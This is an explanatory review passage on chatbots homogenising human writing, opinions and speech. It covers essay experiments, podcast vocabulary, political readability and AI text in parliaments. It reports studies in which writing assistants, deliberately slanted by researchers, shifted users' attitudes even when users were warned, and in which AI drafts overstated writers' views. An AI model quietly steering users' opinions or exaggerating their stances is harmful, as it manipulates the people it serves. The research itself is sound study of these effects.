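ChatGPT users all took the same side of a moral question, rather than a neutral position, in an experiment at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. *Your Brain on ChatGPT* (Kosmyna, Hauptmann and colleagues, 2025) reports that 54 people each wrote three short essays on questions from a US college admissions test. One group of 18 used ChatGPT, a second used a search engine and a third used neither. One question asked whether fortunate people have more of a moral obligation to help others. The ChatGPT users all argued that they do, while essays from the other groups included critiques of philanthropy, according to *A.I. Is Homogenizing Our Thoughts* (Chayka, 2025). Kosmyna described the output to Chayka as "Average everything everywhere all at once", but essays that all take one side are closer to the most common opinion than to an average.

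The sample is too small to support much. Each group wrote 54 essays across nine questions, or about six per question. If three-quarters of people would argue for the obligation anyway, all six essays would do so by chance 18% of the time. In a comment on the study, Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026) note that some of its figures for individual topics rest on only two to four essays per group. They estimate that the study needed about 159 participants. They add that participants complained of having too little time, which may have made them rely on their tools more than usual.

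Most of the publicity was about the study's brain-wave recordings, which showed weaker connections between brain regions among ChatGPT users. Stanković and colleagues also criticise the statistics behind that result. Kosmyna told Nature that the study can't answer questions about long-term effects. The recordings have little bearing on whether people's opinions converge.

Search engines may also influence what people write in essays. Kosmyna and colleagues noticed that people who used one often wrote about homelessness when the topic was philanthropy, and suspected that the search results were the reason. Some people in the search group still criticized philanthropy, perhaps because a page of results gave them several authors to choose from.

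### Suggestions with a slant

An essay that leans one way matters more if its writer comes to believe it. Mor Naaman of Cornell University, who also worked on the study of Indian and American writers, has tested this in several experiments with different colleagues. The first, *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023), asked 1,506 people to write a post on whether social media is good for society. Some had a writing assistant set up to argue for one side. The assistant affected both the opinions in the posts, as rated by 500 independent judges, and the opinions the writers gave in a survey afterwards.

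Sterling Williams-Ceci, Naaman and colleagues followed this with two experiments on 2,582 people, reported in *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues*. The topics included standardised testing, the death penalty and whether felons should vote, according to Science News. The writers' attitudes again moved towards the assistant's position. Digital Watch's *Biased AI suggestions shift societal attitudes* reports that warning people about the bias, before or after they wrote, did not prevent the shift, and that the suggestions changed opinions more than ready-made arguments did. The content of the arguments therefore can't be the whole explanation. The researchers think people persuade themselves by writing the biased view in their own text.

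*Reactive Writers* (2026) offers another explanation. In that study, people accepted only suggestions they agreed with, but the assistant's slant had already determined which ideas they saw. A writer can therefore approve every sentence and still leave out considerations that would have led to a different conclusion. The paper presents this as an explanation for future experiments to test, since its own evidence is not strictly causal.

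In all of these experiments, researchers slanted the assistant on purpose. The experiments show what a consistent slant would do, but not that ordinary chat models have one on any given question. If popular models leaned in different directions, their effects on the public might partly cancel out. However, models from three companies moved the self-driving car essays in a similar direction, which is a reason to doubt that the effects would cancel out.

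### More forceful opinions

*How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* (Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026), the largest study of AI-assisted political writing, found that AI-assisted paragraphs sounded less neutral than those people wrote themselves. In the study, 1,501 British adults each considered three political proposals from a pool of 100. For each proposal, they rated their agreement, listed their reasons and wrote a paragraph. Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek V3 or ChatGPT-4o then wrote a paragraph based on the rating, the reasons or the person's own paragraph, and participants could edit it until it reflected their opinion. They made changes in only 23% of cases, and preferred the AI version to their own in 63%.

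More than 10,000 other people rated the paragraphs without knowing who or what had written them. With AI, writers seemed 4.5 points more extreme on a 100-point scale and 7.8 points more confident. They also seemed more alike on 22 of the 29 traits rated. For example, the least confident writers gained about 18 points of apparent confidence, while the most confident gained less than three. The debate may therefore have kept opinions on both sides but lost the people who sounded hesitant.

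The difference from the money essays may depend on whether the model was given the writer's position. Röttger and colleagues always provided it, and the model argued for it. Abdulhai and colleagues' participants could ask for an essay without stating a position, which left the model to choose one or avoid taking one. No experiment has compared the two situations directly, and the topics and models also differed. If this explanation is right, a person who wants help with an opinion piece should state the opinion first, then check that the draft doesn't overstate it.

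It may be hard to get people to check AI drafts for exaggeration. In follow-up studies, warnings that AI makes opinions seem more extreme did not lead people to edit more. Telling the model to preserve the writer's stance didn't significantly reduce the exaggeration either. Having software choose the least distorted of several drafts cut it from 7.4 points to 3.4. But the share of cases in which writers preferred the AI version to their own then fell from 59% to 49%, partly because the chosen drafts also sounded less clear and confident. A company that wants satisfied users therefore has little incentive to adopt this method.

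### A default view and the ability to leave it

Dierking and colleagues use the term *default collapse* for a model keeping to one perspective when the prompt doesn't specify any. They distinguish this from a loss of *steerability*, the ability to take a different perspective on request. A model that normally suggests recipes with meat has a narrow default, but it's still steerable if it switches when a user mentions being vegan. If it keeps suggesting chicken, it isn't steerable in this respect, which is a more serious problem.

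In experiments with one-sided training data, supervised fine-tuning moved models' default answers to the trained side on nearly all test questions within a small fraction of the first pass through the data. Steerability declined more slowly. Some models that no longer picked the other side's answer from a list could still argue for it in their own words, though that ability also declined with more training.

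Dierking and colleagues restored much of the models' steerability by training them only to recognise which answer matched a requested view. This left the default mostly unchanged, so a developer could keep a cautious default without giving up the ability to argue other views. The researchers stress that the experiments do not describe commercial models, because companies train on a mixture of goals and not on one side of a single value.

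### How much blandness developers intend

Developers ask for some of this neutrality. The 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec, a public document on how its models should behave, told models to take an objective point of view by default, describe the significant views on a disputed question fairly and avoid treating weak and strong evidence as equal. Models were generally to take no stance on moral questions unless nearly everyone would agree on the answer. On contested political questions, Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for Claude tells it to give balanced information, use neutral wording and, like a civil servant, not volunteer its opinions. It also tells Claude to state well-established facts plainly and to make the strongest case for a view when a user asks for it.

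In Dierking and colleagues' terms, these rules combine a neutral default with steerability. They explain why a model might decline to say whether a city should ban cars, but they don't justify writing a neutral essay for a user who has an opinion, because the essay is meant to express the user's view. They also don't explain why ChatGPT users agreed about philanthropy or why the edits favoured self-driving cars, so some of the sameness is probably a by-product of training rather than a policy.

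The main argument for balance is that a popular chat model may discuss the same question with millions of people, whereas a newspaper columnist who takes sides competes with other columnists. If the model leans one way, it could push all of them that way, and the slanted-suggestion experiments indicate that a warning label would not protect them. Nobody elected the companies to exercise such influence, and users with opposing politics need to be able to trust the same product.

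Somebody still has to decide which questions are contested and which views deserve a mention. A list that looks balanced can leave out a whole side. Chayka describes a Meta chatbot that, when asked whether AI might surpass human intelligence, gave four future scenarios, all of them good. Some critics argue that such average-sounding text spreads the values of dominant groups. Even a fair summary can narrow debate if everyone gets the same one, since people may then repeat the same few arguments for each side and never encounter unusual ones.

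Dierking and colleagues propose an alternative in which developers decide how often each perspective should appear and train the model to stay close to those shares. In early tests, this training moved a model's answers towards the chosen mix while the model continued to improve on a separate goal. In the city divided over cars, such a model could argue for the ban in 45% of its answers and against it in 35%. Across the city, arguments would appear in proportion to their support, but each resident would get one side at random, possibly without knowing it. A balanced answer tells each resident more but gives everyone much the same text.

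When a model writes in a user's name, it could avoid this choice by asking what the user thinks before drafting. That would keep the disagreements people already have, although Röttger and colleagues' results suggest that the drafts would need toning down.

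## Public writing and speech since ChatGPT

Experiments can show that a chatbot changes its users' work, but the effect on public language also depends on how many people use chatbots and how much of the output they publish. Pew Research Center's *How much of the internet is written with AI?* (2026) ran detection software on 490,000 English-language pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. The National's *One in three new web pages shows signs of AI generation* (2026) reports that 9.6% of pages in the July 2026 sample showed signs that AI had written or substantially edited them. Among pages published after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, the share was 35%.

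The 35% figure is less certain because, as Pew Research Center notes, only 10% to 15% of pages carry a publication date, and those pages are not a random selection. A separate study of pages from the Internet Archive also found 35%. Detection errors can't explain much of the rise. In 2021, before ChatGPT existed, the software flagged about 1% of .com pages, and nearly all of those were probably mistakes. In early 2026 it flagged about 9% of .com pages and 5% of .org pages, but still only about 1% of .edu and .gov pages. These percentages count every page equally, regardless of how many people read it.

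### Less variation from text to text

A web full of AI-written pages could still contain varied writing. *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues, 2025) tests whether writing has become more alike. The paper, published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in August 2026, includes three studies that use seven datasets and more than 880,000 texts. The first study begins with 318,490 stories from a Reddit forum for creative writing, 379,583 articles from the local news network Patch, and 80,238 abstracts of computer science papers. All three collections start in January 2018. The news articles end in November 2023, and the stories and abstracts end in November 2024.

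Sourati and colleagues measured five features of each text's linguistic complexity. Four describe its vocabulary, such as the proportion of different words and the number of words that occur only once. The fifth is the average distance between grammatically linked words. For every month, they calculated the *variance* of each feature, which shows how widely the texts spread around their average, and averaged the five variances. They then fitted this equation:

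$$\text{variance}_m = a + b\,\text{Time}_m + c\,\text{Onset}_m + d\,\text{Post}_m$$

Time is counted from the start of the series. Onset is 0 before ChatGPT's release and 1 after it, and Post is the time since the release. A negative c means a sudden drop at the release, and a negative d means the trend had a lower slope afterwards than before.

| | Trend before the release | Jump at the release | Change in trend afterwards |
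|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit stories | Not significant | Not significant | Downward |
| Local news | Slightly upward | Large drop | Downward, barely significant |
| Abstracts | Downward | Not significant | Downward |

When ChatGPT was released, variability dropped significantly only in local news, and the estimate for Reddit points towards a rise. The paper's discussion nevertheless says that the release coincided with "a sharp drop in variability", and Scimex's *Chatbots are making our writing more similar* (2026) repeats the phrase. The gradual decline after the release is better supported, because it appears in all three series. Abstracts had already been growing more alike for years, so ChatGPT can at most have accelerated that trend.

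To connect the decline to AI use, Sourati and colleagues estimated the monthly share of AI-written texts with a detector called Binoculars. They then ran a *Granger test* to see whether adding past AI use to the variance's own history improved forecasts of the variance. It did for Reddit and the abstracts but not for local news, the only series with a sudden drop.

The Reddit result is also fragile. That test looks back over 20 months, so it estimates about 40 coefficients from about 60 months of data. Even a solid result would show only that AI use comes before the change, not that it causes it. For example, an influx of new members could bring more chatbot users to a forum and also change the kind of stories people post there.

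### Less varied does not mean simpler

The average complexity of a group of essays can rise while the variance falls. Suppose three essays score 40, 50 and 60 for complexity. Their average is 50 and their variance is about 67. If the same writers' next essays score 58, 60 and 62, the average rises to 60 and the variance falls to about 3, which means the essays have become more complex on average and much more alike in complexity.

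In all three series of real data, the average level of the complexity features also rose after ChatGPT's release while their variance fell. Scimex's summary says that higher AI use "continued to reduce the complexity of language", but the study found that only the variance fell, so it does not support the claim that chatbots have made public writing simpler.

One possible explanation is that AI help makes the plainest texts more elaborate and changes the elaborate ones less. Monthly averages can't show whether this happened. The features also partly depend on length, so changes in text length could affect both the average and the variance. A high score is weak evidence of good thinking, because a writer can express a simple idea in rare words and long sentences.

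### Rewriting texts from before ChatGPT

An experiment by Sourati and colleagues avoids the problem of other changes over time. They had GPT-3.5, Llama 3 and Gemini Pro rewrite 1,000 Reddit stories and 1,000 abstracts from before ChatGPT. One prompt asked only for a rephrasing, and another asked for the best syntax and grammar and any other necessary revisions. They compared the variance of an overall complexity score before and after rewriting.

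The variance fell significantly in 10 of the 12 combinations of model, prompt and type of text. The paper gives the range of significant reductions as 21% to 50%, but its tables also include one of 18% and, for speeches from the US Congress, one of 58%. The researchers also tried ten other prompts with GPT-3.5, such as requests for clearer or more formal text, and these mostly had a similar effect.

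Rewriting often makes style more uniform, but the effect depends on the model and the text. Llama's grammar revisions raised the variance among abstracts from 0.0090 to 0.0111, and GPT-3.5 left the variance among a set of student essays almost unchanged with both main prompts. The experiment also assumes that writers accept every change, but in co-writing experiments, people's own edits restored some of the lost variety.

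Sourati and colleagues conclude that the rewrites preserved the meaning. In 87% of cases, the embeddings of the original and rewritten texts had a cosine similarity above 0.95. This is weak evidence that the rewrites kept specific claims, since embeddings can be similar even when an argument is reversed. Four of the researchers also compared 20 pairs of Reddit texts and gave them an average similarity rating of 2.97 out of 3, but the sample was small and the raters knew the project.

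### Clues to who wrote a text

People's word choices carry some information about them, which psychologists use to study personality and mental health. For their second study, Sourati and colleagues used student essays, Facebook posts, speeches from Congress and responses to news articles, all by people whose traits they knew. They trained software to predict the traits from the original texts, then tested it on rewritten versions. The table gives the F1 score, a measure of accuracy on which 1 is perfect.

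| Trait | Original | Rewritten | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age group | 0.35 | 0.26 | 0.24 |
| Political party | 0.66 | 0.59 | 0.49 |
| Gender | 0.69 | 0.62 | 0.50 |
| Personality | 0.66 | 0.60 | 0.51 |
| Moral values | 0.64 | 0.58 | 0.52 |
| Empathy | 0.66 | 0.60 | 0.54 |

For most traits, rewriting removed between a third and a half of the software's advantage over guessing, but for age it removed about 85%. The new errors were also skewed, as the software more often classified authors as older, male or Democratic, and less often as highly empathetic.

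Because the software was trained only on original texts, it might have done worse on any unfamiliar style, even if the clues were still there. The third study avoids this problem by directly checking known links between word use and traits. Some links weakened. The difference between men's and women's use of negative emotion words fell from 0.25 standard deviations to 0.09. But other links that the paper treats as lost barely changed. The correlation between extraversion and pronoun use fell from 0.064 to 0.055, just enough to make it statistically insignificant. The link between neuroticism and negative emotion words remained intact.

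Losing these clues has advantages too. A psychologist may miss a sign of depression, but an employer or a government will also find it harder to profile people from their writing.

### Chatbot words in unscripted talk

In *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication*, Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2024) searched podcasts for words that ChatGPT tends to use, because people talking without a script have to think of the words themselves. A writer can paste in a word without adding it to their own vocabulary, and a politician can read one from a prepared speech.

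The July 2026 version of the study starts with 1.4 million English-language episodes published since 2017. The researchers used software to select episodes in which at least two people took turns speaking. To separate real conversation from scripted dialogue, three people rated 399 episodes by listening for hesitations, filler words and corrections. The researchers trained a classifier on these ratings, and it was about 90% accurate on episodes it had not seen. This left 824,634 episodes, or 737,083 hours, probably including some scripted material.

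To find the words ChatGPT uses more often than people do, Yakura and colleagues had OpenAI's models edit scientific abstracts written by people, then compared the edited versions with the originals. "Delve" ranked first, followed by words such as "underscore", "boast" and "meticulous".

An increase in "delve" after November 2022 would mean little without an estimate of how often people would have said it anyway. The *synthetic control* method builds one from other words. For each favoured word, the researchers chose 100 "donor" words with a similar history over the six years before ChatGPT. They excluded close synonyms, which "delve" might displace, and words that ChatGPT itself uses unusually often or rarely. They then gave each donor j a weight w_j so that the weighted average followed the favoured word's earlier path as closely as possible. The weights can't be negative and must add up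 to 1. After the release, the estimated effect in month t is the gap

$$\text{gap}_t = y_t - \sum_j w_j\, y_{j,t}$$

where y is the logarithm of the share of episodes that contain a word.

Between 13 and 18 months after ChatGPT's release, "delve" appeared in 44% more science and technology podcast episodes than its synthetic control predicted. When Yakura and colleagues repeated the procedure with each of the 100 donor words in place of "delve", none departed as far from its earlier fit. The increase was 32% in education podcasts, 31% in business podcasts and 9% in a sample from all categories, while sports podcasts showed a slight decline. So the change was clearest in fields where people probably used ChatGPT most.

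Use of "delve" peaked around the middle of 2024 and then fell. In the last six months of data, up to April 2026, it was 15% below the predicted level in science and technology podcasts and 35% below in the sample from all categories. By then the press had made "delve" a well-known sign of AI text, and OpenAI's newer models used it less. Speakers may have started to avoid it. Other words, including "boast", "meticulous" and "showcase", stayed above their predicted levels.

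Of the 36 words that ChatGPT favoured most, 28 became more common after its release relative to their controls, and eight became less common. The statistical evidence was strong for 13 of the increases and two of the decreases.

### Mugs, cups and a three-minute break

Yakura and colleagues ran an experiment to test whether talking to a chatbot is enough to change how somebody speaks, which the podcast data can't show. The experiment was preregistered, meaning they published their plan before collecting data. They recruited 496 people to play a picture-guessing game with a chatbot. The chatbot consistently used one of two synonyms, such as "mug" instead of "cup", chosen at random for each player. After each round, players described the picture aloud.

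Participants then spent three minutes on unrelated puzzles before describing new pictures without the chatbot. They used the chatbot's word 58% of the time and the alternative 23% of the time. When asked which word they preferred, they chose the chatbot's in 63% of cases, compared with the 50% expected if it had no influence. Only 15 people said they had noticed anything about the chatbot's vocabulary.

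Because people were randomly assigned which word they saw, the chatbot must have caused the difference. The effect may not be specific to chatbots, since people also pick up words from each other in conversation, and Yakura and colleagues describe the two effects as comparable in size. But a few chatbots talk to hundreds of millions of people, so one source can spread the same word widely. The experiment also can't show how long the habit lasts, because people were tested only minutes after the game.

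### News in 34 languages

Chatbots could make languages other than English more uniform too. For *AI-Associated Lexical Shifts Across 34 Languages*, Juzek (2026) gave GPT-4.1 mini the first halves of up to 100,000 news sentences per language, all from 2020 and 2021, and compared the model's endings with the real ones. In English, the model used "emphasize" in 5,180 endings, while the journalists had used it in 16. Verbs with that meaning were among the words the model overused in 24 of the 34 languages, and nouns for "importance" were among them in 20.

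Juzek then compared news from 2020–2021 with news from 2023–2024. The 20 words the model most overused in each language became more common in 26 languages and less common in eight. Their frequency rose by 15.1% on average, while that of comparison words, which the model and journalists used equally often, fell by 4.5%. For the top 50 words, the average increase was 9.9%.

The changes behind these averages range from an 89% increase in Romanian to a 33% decrease in Persian. Use of the words also fell by more than 20% in Japanese and Korean. Chatbots probably did not cause such large decreases in words that they use especially often, so something else must also affect the figures. One possible cause is the mix of newspapers, which varies from year to year. The collection does not record where each sentence came from, so Juzek could not correct for this. The subject of the news may matter too.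 "Innovative" and similar adjectives are on the model's list in 18 languages, and journalists may need them more often because they now write so much about AI.

In the ten languages with records back to 2012, use of three groups of favoured words, including the "emphasize" verbs, was fairly stable or rose slowly until 2022 and then rose faster. Juzek takes this as a sign that AI may be amplifying existing tendencies, but stresses that the evidence is only correlational.

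### Other causes

Many things changed around the end of 2022, and a before-and-after comparison can't separate their effects. The pandemic is the clearest example in the podcasts. "Vaccine" and "virus" declined sharply in the years after ChatGPT's release because people had less reason to mention them. "GPU" and "Python" became more common as interest in machine learning grew, and so did "prompt", because people needed a word for what they type into a chatbot. An analysis that looked only for words whose frequency changed would have picked up all of these.

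"Delve" and "meticulous" don't belong to any particular subject, so a change in topics is a less likely explanation for their rise. Yakura and colleagues also chose words that ChatGPT tends to use, not words whose use had already risen. To check the timing, they repeated the analysis as if ChatGPT had come out in each of 28 earlier months. The average effect on these words was close to zero for those dates and became large only when the test period reached the real release. An ordinary fashion could still explain the rise of one or two of the words, but so many of them are unlikely to have risen at that moment by coincidence.

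The evidence that ChatGPT changed some spoken words is therefore stronger than the evidence that it reduced variety in writing. The podcast study predicted which words would change, had a control for each and confirmed the mechanism in a randomised experiment. Sourati and colleagues' time series had no comparable group of writers without chatbot access. Their rewriting experiment provides a plausible mechanism, but it can't show how much of the decline in variety on Reddit or in abstracts came from AI.

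Sourati and colleagues needed Binoculars only to link the decline in variance to AI use, not to measure the decline itself, and the podcast study used no AI-text detector. Detection errors are therefore a bigger concern for estimates such as Pew's, and they could become more common. Detectors look for patterns typical of AI text, so if people adopt those patterns themselves, the software may flag more human writing than it did in 2021.

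### From words to thoughts

Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani warn in *The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought* (2025) that uniform AI text may constrain public discourse and reinforce dominant ways of reasoning. In the later study, Sourati and colleagues suggest that less varied language could, at an extreme, narrow what people can think. They quote George Orwell's *1984*, in which a government removes words from the language for that purpose.

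Neither the writing study nor the podcast study measured anyone's thinking. Sourati and colleagues report that the models in the rewriting experiment made style more uniform while preserving meaning. If so, style can become more uniform without ideas doing the same, which counts against a tight link between style and thought. A podcast host who says "delve into" instead of "explore" hasn't changed an opinion, and "mug" and "cup" were interchangeable in the experiment by design.

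A new word can become popular without making language more uniform. Suppose speakers choose "explore" 70% of the time, "examine" 28% and "delve" 2%. If the split changes to 65%, 25% and 10%, the effective number of words, a measure of variety, rises from 2.0 to 2.4. Variety falls only once the new word starts to crowd out the others. Juzek cites a study of English news that found more AI-style vocabulary but no clear evidence of homogenisation.

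Opinions might still spread the way words do. Yakura and colleagues ask whether chatbots also pass on associations and patterns of thinking without people noticing, but their experiment didn't test this. The experiments with slanted writing assistants come closer to showing it, because participants' stated opinions moved towards the assistant's position. To find such an effect in podcasts, researchers would have to track speakers' positions and reasons and compare them with those chatbots favour.

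## Political language before and after chatbots

The podcast study's data went back only to 2017, but legislatures have published transcripts for well over a century, so researchers can check whether political language was already getting simpler before chatbots arrived. Most use a readability formula, and the answer depends heavily on what the formula counts.

### How readability formulas work

The Flesch–Kincaid grade level estimates how many years of schooling a reader needs to follow a text. Schoonvelde, Brosius and colleagues (2019), in *Liberals lecture, conservatives communicate*, give it as

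$$\text{grade} = 0.39\,\frac{\text{words}}{\text{sentences}} + 11.8\,\frac{\text{syllables}}{\text{words}} - 15.59$$

The sentence "The council should ban cars from the centre because the air there breaks legal limits, and it should use the money saved on road repairs to run many more buses" has 30 words and 39 syllables, which gives it a grade of 11.45. Replacing the comma with a full stop makes two sentences of 15 words each and lowers the grade by almost six years of schooling, to 5.60, although the argument and the words stay the same.

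Syllable counts are also a rough guide to difficulty. A formula that uses them rates "tort" as easier than "television", and it gives a sentence the same grade if its words are shuffled. Flesch (1979), in *How to Write Plain English*, admitted that such a formula may look crude, but insisted that it works because it reflects how people read.

There is some evidence that readability formulas can measure how hard political text is to read. In *Measuring and Explaining Political Sophistication through Textual Complexity*, Benoit, Munger and Spirling had people compare the difficulty of thousands of pairs of political snippets, and used the results to build a new measure that includes how rare the words are. According to Schoonvelde and colleagues, an older Flesch formula based on sentence length and word length picked the harder snippet 72% of the time, and the new features improved on that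 only slightly. The formulas are therefore usable for comparing texts of the same kind and period, but they are riskier over a century because habits of punctuation and speechmaking change.

### Signs of a decline

The clearest evidence that political language has become simpler comes from the US Congress. Kansas State University's *Computer analysis shows that political speeches now use simpler language* (2020) describes a study of nearly two million speeches from 1873 to 2010. Their reading level rose from about the eighth grade in the 19th century to the tenth in the 1970s. It has fallen since 1976 and has been below the ninth grade this century. Speakers' vocabulary also grew until the early 1970s and then shrank.

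This study used the Coleman–Liau index, which depends much less on sentence length:

$$\text{grade} = 0.0588\,L - 0.296\,S - 15.8$$

L is the number of letters per 100 words and S the number of sentences per 100 words. Splitting 30-word sentences in half lowers this grade by only about one. Shorter sentences alone would explain a one-grade fall only if average sentence length dropped from, say, 20 words to 12. So shorter words probably account for a good part of the decline.

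Germany's Bundestag shows a similar trend over a shorter period. Researchers scored 132,778 speeches from 1991 to 2021 with LIX, a formula that adds the average sentence length to the percentage of words with more than six letters. The average score fell from about 50 in the early 1990s to about 46 in 2017–2021, and it fell in every party. LIX is more sensitive to sentence length, since cutting four words from the average sentence would lower the score by four points even if the vocabulary stayed the same.

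Aroyehun, Simchon and colleagues (2025), in *Computational analysis of US congressional speeches*, measured something closer to the content of debate. They listed 49 keywords for evidence-based language, such as "fact" and "proof", and 35 for intuition-based language, such as "guess" and "believe". They computed an embedding for each list and for each of eight million speeches given between 1879 and 2022. A speech's score is its cosine similarity to the evidence list minus its similarity to the intuition list.

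The average score peaked in the 1975–76 session and then fell to the lowest level on record. Both parties' scores fell, though the Republicans' dropped more sharply in 2021–22. Giving every topic equal weight produced much the same trend, so a change in what Congress talks about does not explain the decline. Earlier dips included one around 1900 and another during the Great Depression.

This score measures the balance between the language of evidence and the language of belief, so it can fall because speakers talk more about beliefs, even if they cite as many facts as before. It doesn't measure complexity, since "The facts prove it" is as simple as "I believe it". It doesn't measure truth either, because a speaker can state a falsehood in the language of evidence. Still, it captures something that readability formulas miss, and a change in the use of full stops can't explain a fall in the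 score.

Nearly all of these speeches predate ChatGPT, so chatbots cannot have caused either decline in Congress. The Kansas State researchers suggest that live radio and television coverage, which expanded from the 1970s, led members to address the public instead of each other. Aroyehun and colleagues found that evidence-based language fell as the parties grew further apart. They say party leaders' control over who speaks may also have contributed.

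### The case against a general decline

Claims of decline had mostly relied on the State of the Union, the president's annual address to Congress. In *Dumbing down?*, Benoit, Munger and Spirling (2019) also examined Supreme Court rulings, the Congressional Record and presidential executive orders, with American texts going back to 1790, as well as British party manifestos and broadcasts. They found no general simplification and attributed much of the measured change to a stylistic preference for shorter sentences.

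An article in Good Authority, a political science site, explains that the State of the Union is a misleading measure of how political language has changed, because presidents used to send it to Congress in writing and now usually deliver it as a speech. Executive orders, which are still written, have become much harder to read. On the older Flesch scale, a text the average fifth-grader can easily understand scores 100, and a typical article in Harvard's student newspaper scores 54. By 2009 the average executive order scored below zero, because the orders had begun to include long justifications and detailed instructions.

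The results for Congress don't contradict this as much as they seem to. The reading level of speeches declined after 1976, but it had risen for a century before that, and it ended slightly above its 1873 level.

A politician's language also depends heavily on the setting. Newspapers reported that Donald Trump spoke like a fifth-grader during the 2016 campaign, but his State of the Union addresses have the longest words on average of any president's from Reagan to Biden, according to Savoy (2024), *How good is GPT at writing political speeches for the White House?*

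Another question is whether the apparent trends in sentences are really trends in punctuation. The linguist Mark Liberman raises it in *Historical trends in English sentence length and syntactic complexity*, and Henry Oliver makes a fuller case that they are in *The triumph of logical English* (Works in Progress, 2025). Writers now often use a full stop where they once used a colon or a semicolon, and by one count semicolons have fallen from one in every 90 words in 1781 to one in every 390 today. Oliver joins several of his own sentences with semicolons, as an 18th-century writer might have done, and the result is hardly more difficult to read.

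This problem is worse for parliamentary debates, because the official reporters who transcribe a speech decide where its sentences end. If they began to use full stops more often, the measured complexity would fall even if members spoke exactly as before. This could affect LIX and Flesch–Kincaid scores considerably, but would have less effect on the Coleman–Liau index and almost none on the evidence score.

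Together, the studies indicate that speeches in Congress and the Bundestag have become simpler in recent decades, and that those in Congress now contain less of the language of evidence relative to the language of belief. The studies do not show that political language as a whole has been getting simpler for centuries.

### What simpler speech is good for

Even a real simplification of political language may be welcome. Lyndon Johnson told his speechwriters, "I want four-letter words, and I want four sentences to the paragraph." More people can take part in a debate if they can follow it. Schoonvelde and colleagues cite research in which people were less likely to vote on ballot questions written in complex language, and other studies in which politicians spoke more simply to less educated constituents. Complicated language also lets politicians avoid clear commitments, and voters can't hold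 them to promises they don't understand.

Simple language does not necessarily reflect simple thinking. From 2017 to 2021, the right-wing populist Alternative for Germany gave the most complex speeches of any party in the Bundestag, although critics often accuse populists of offering easy answers. The European Union's policy proposals have become more readable over time, even as the policies have grown more complicated. Simplification does harm when it removes the reasons, trade-offs or evidence, and a readability formula cannot detect that.

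### Chatbots in the British and Swedish parliaments

Suvanto, McGlinchey and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting undisclosed LLM-generated content in parliamentary texts*, estimated how much parliamentary writing now comes from chatbots. They examined 4,209 written statements from the UK Parliament, starting in 2021, and 13,565 motions from Sweden's Riksdag, starting in autumn 2021, both through April 2026. They chose written texts because transcribed speech contains traces of spontaneous talk that chatbots rarely imitate.

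To train a detector, they took 1,400 pre-2021 texts in each language. Google's Gemini summarised each one and then, in a new session, wrote a full text from the summary, as a politician might ask it to. For the British texts, they also used OpenAI's GPT-5 mini. This gave them human and AI texts on the same subjects, which they split into paragraphs.

The detector gives every common word and pair of words a weight, positive if AI uses it more and negative if people do. It adds up the weights in a passage and labels the passage as AI-written if the total, s, is zero or more:

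$$s = \alpha + \sum_i w_i f_i$$

Here f_i counts how often feature i occurs, w_i is its weight and α is a constant. For example, "UK" suggests a human writer and "United Kingdom" suggests a chatbot. But no single word determines the result. In one AI-written paragraph, changing "United Kingdom" to "UK" lowered the total only from about 13.6 to 8.8.

The detector was right on 95% of the English paragraphs set aside for testing and 97% of the Swedish ones. It wrongly flagged 6.2% of human-written paragraphs in English and 4.3% in Swedish. Those error rates would be a serious problem in a statement with a dozen paragraphs, so for the main analysis Suvanto and colleagues counted only paragraphs whose totals were far from zero. They also separately tested each text as a whole. The table shows the share of texts each method flagged.

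| UK statements | Whole text | At least one paragraph | Swedish motions | Whole text | At least one paragraph |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 0.1% | 2.4% | | | |
| 2022 | 0.1% | 3.5% | 2021–22 | under 0.1% | 1.0% |
| 2023 | 0.1% | 4.4% | 2022–23 | 0.1% | 1.7% |
| 2024 | 0.3% | 6.1% | 2023–24 | 1.9% | 4.1% |
| 2025 | 0.2% | 8.1% | 2024–25 | 4.7% | 8.0% |
| 2026, to April | 2.1% | 15.5% | 2025–26 | 6.5% | 9.4% |

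The first row for each country predates ChatGPT, so any detections there are false alarms. The whole-text test produced only one in each country. The paragraph test produced more, and if its error rate has stayed the same, the true shares for the latest period are about 13% in the UK and 8.5% in Sweden. That rate may have changed. The British figure rose by about one percentage point in 2022, almost all of which preceded ChatGPT's release, though a difference that small could be chance.

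The Swedish increase is convincing because it appears in both tests and the sample is large. The British evidence is less consistent. Suvanto and colleagues describe a steady rise in both parliaments, but the whole-text figure for the UK barely changed until 2026, and that year's jump is probably based on a few statements from four months. The detector may also miss texts that a person edited heavily, and Suvanto and colleagues trained it on the output of recent models, which may differ from what chatbots wrote in 2023.

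The two sets of documents also have different kinds of author. Swedish members of parliament submit motions to propose policies. British written statements are announcements by ministers, which officials usually help draft. Chalmers University of Technology's *MPs are using AI to help write parliamentary motions* calls both "motions", but the British figures provide little evidence about ordinary members. The university reports no significant differences between political parties.

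Suvanto and colleagues searched the texts for chatbot names and related terms, and found no disclosures of AI use. International guidelines recommend disclosure but don't require it.

### Speeches in other parliaments

AI-written text seems to be more common in debates than in ministers' statements. Hindustan Times' *AI-written speeches are taking over politics* (2026), republished from The Economist, reports that British members are avid users of AI but that Australian and Canadian members use it more. Smith's *MPs increasingly relying on digital asbestos* (2026) puts AI's share at about a tenth of the words spoken in the British House of Commons and a fifth in Canada's. Smith, a Canadian political journalist, wonders whether the Canadian figure is too high, because detectors make mistakes and many members already recite formulaic talking points.

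A small test in Wales is some evidence against that doubt. In *If Anyone Builds it, Everyone Lies*, Allen (2026) ran 600 extracts from the Welsh parliament through Pangram, the detector used in the study of AI-written peer reviews. It flagged none of the 300 extracts from before ChatGPT, which suggests a false-alarm rate of no more than about 1% on this kind of speech. It flagged 43 of the 300 later extracts. The flagged share rose from 1% in 2024–25 to 15% in early 2026 and 27% after that year's election. Allen did not choose the extracts to be representative, so they are better evidence that the share rose than of how much it rose.

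### The US Congress

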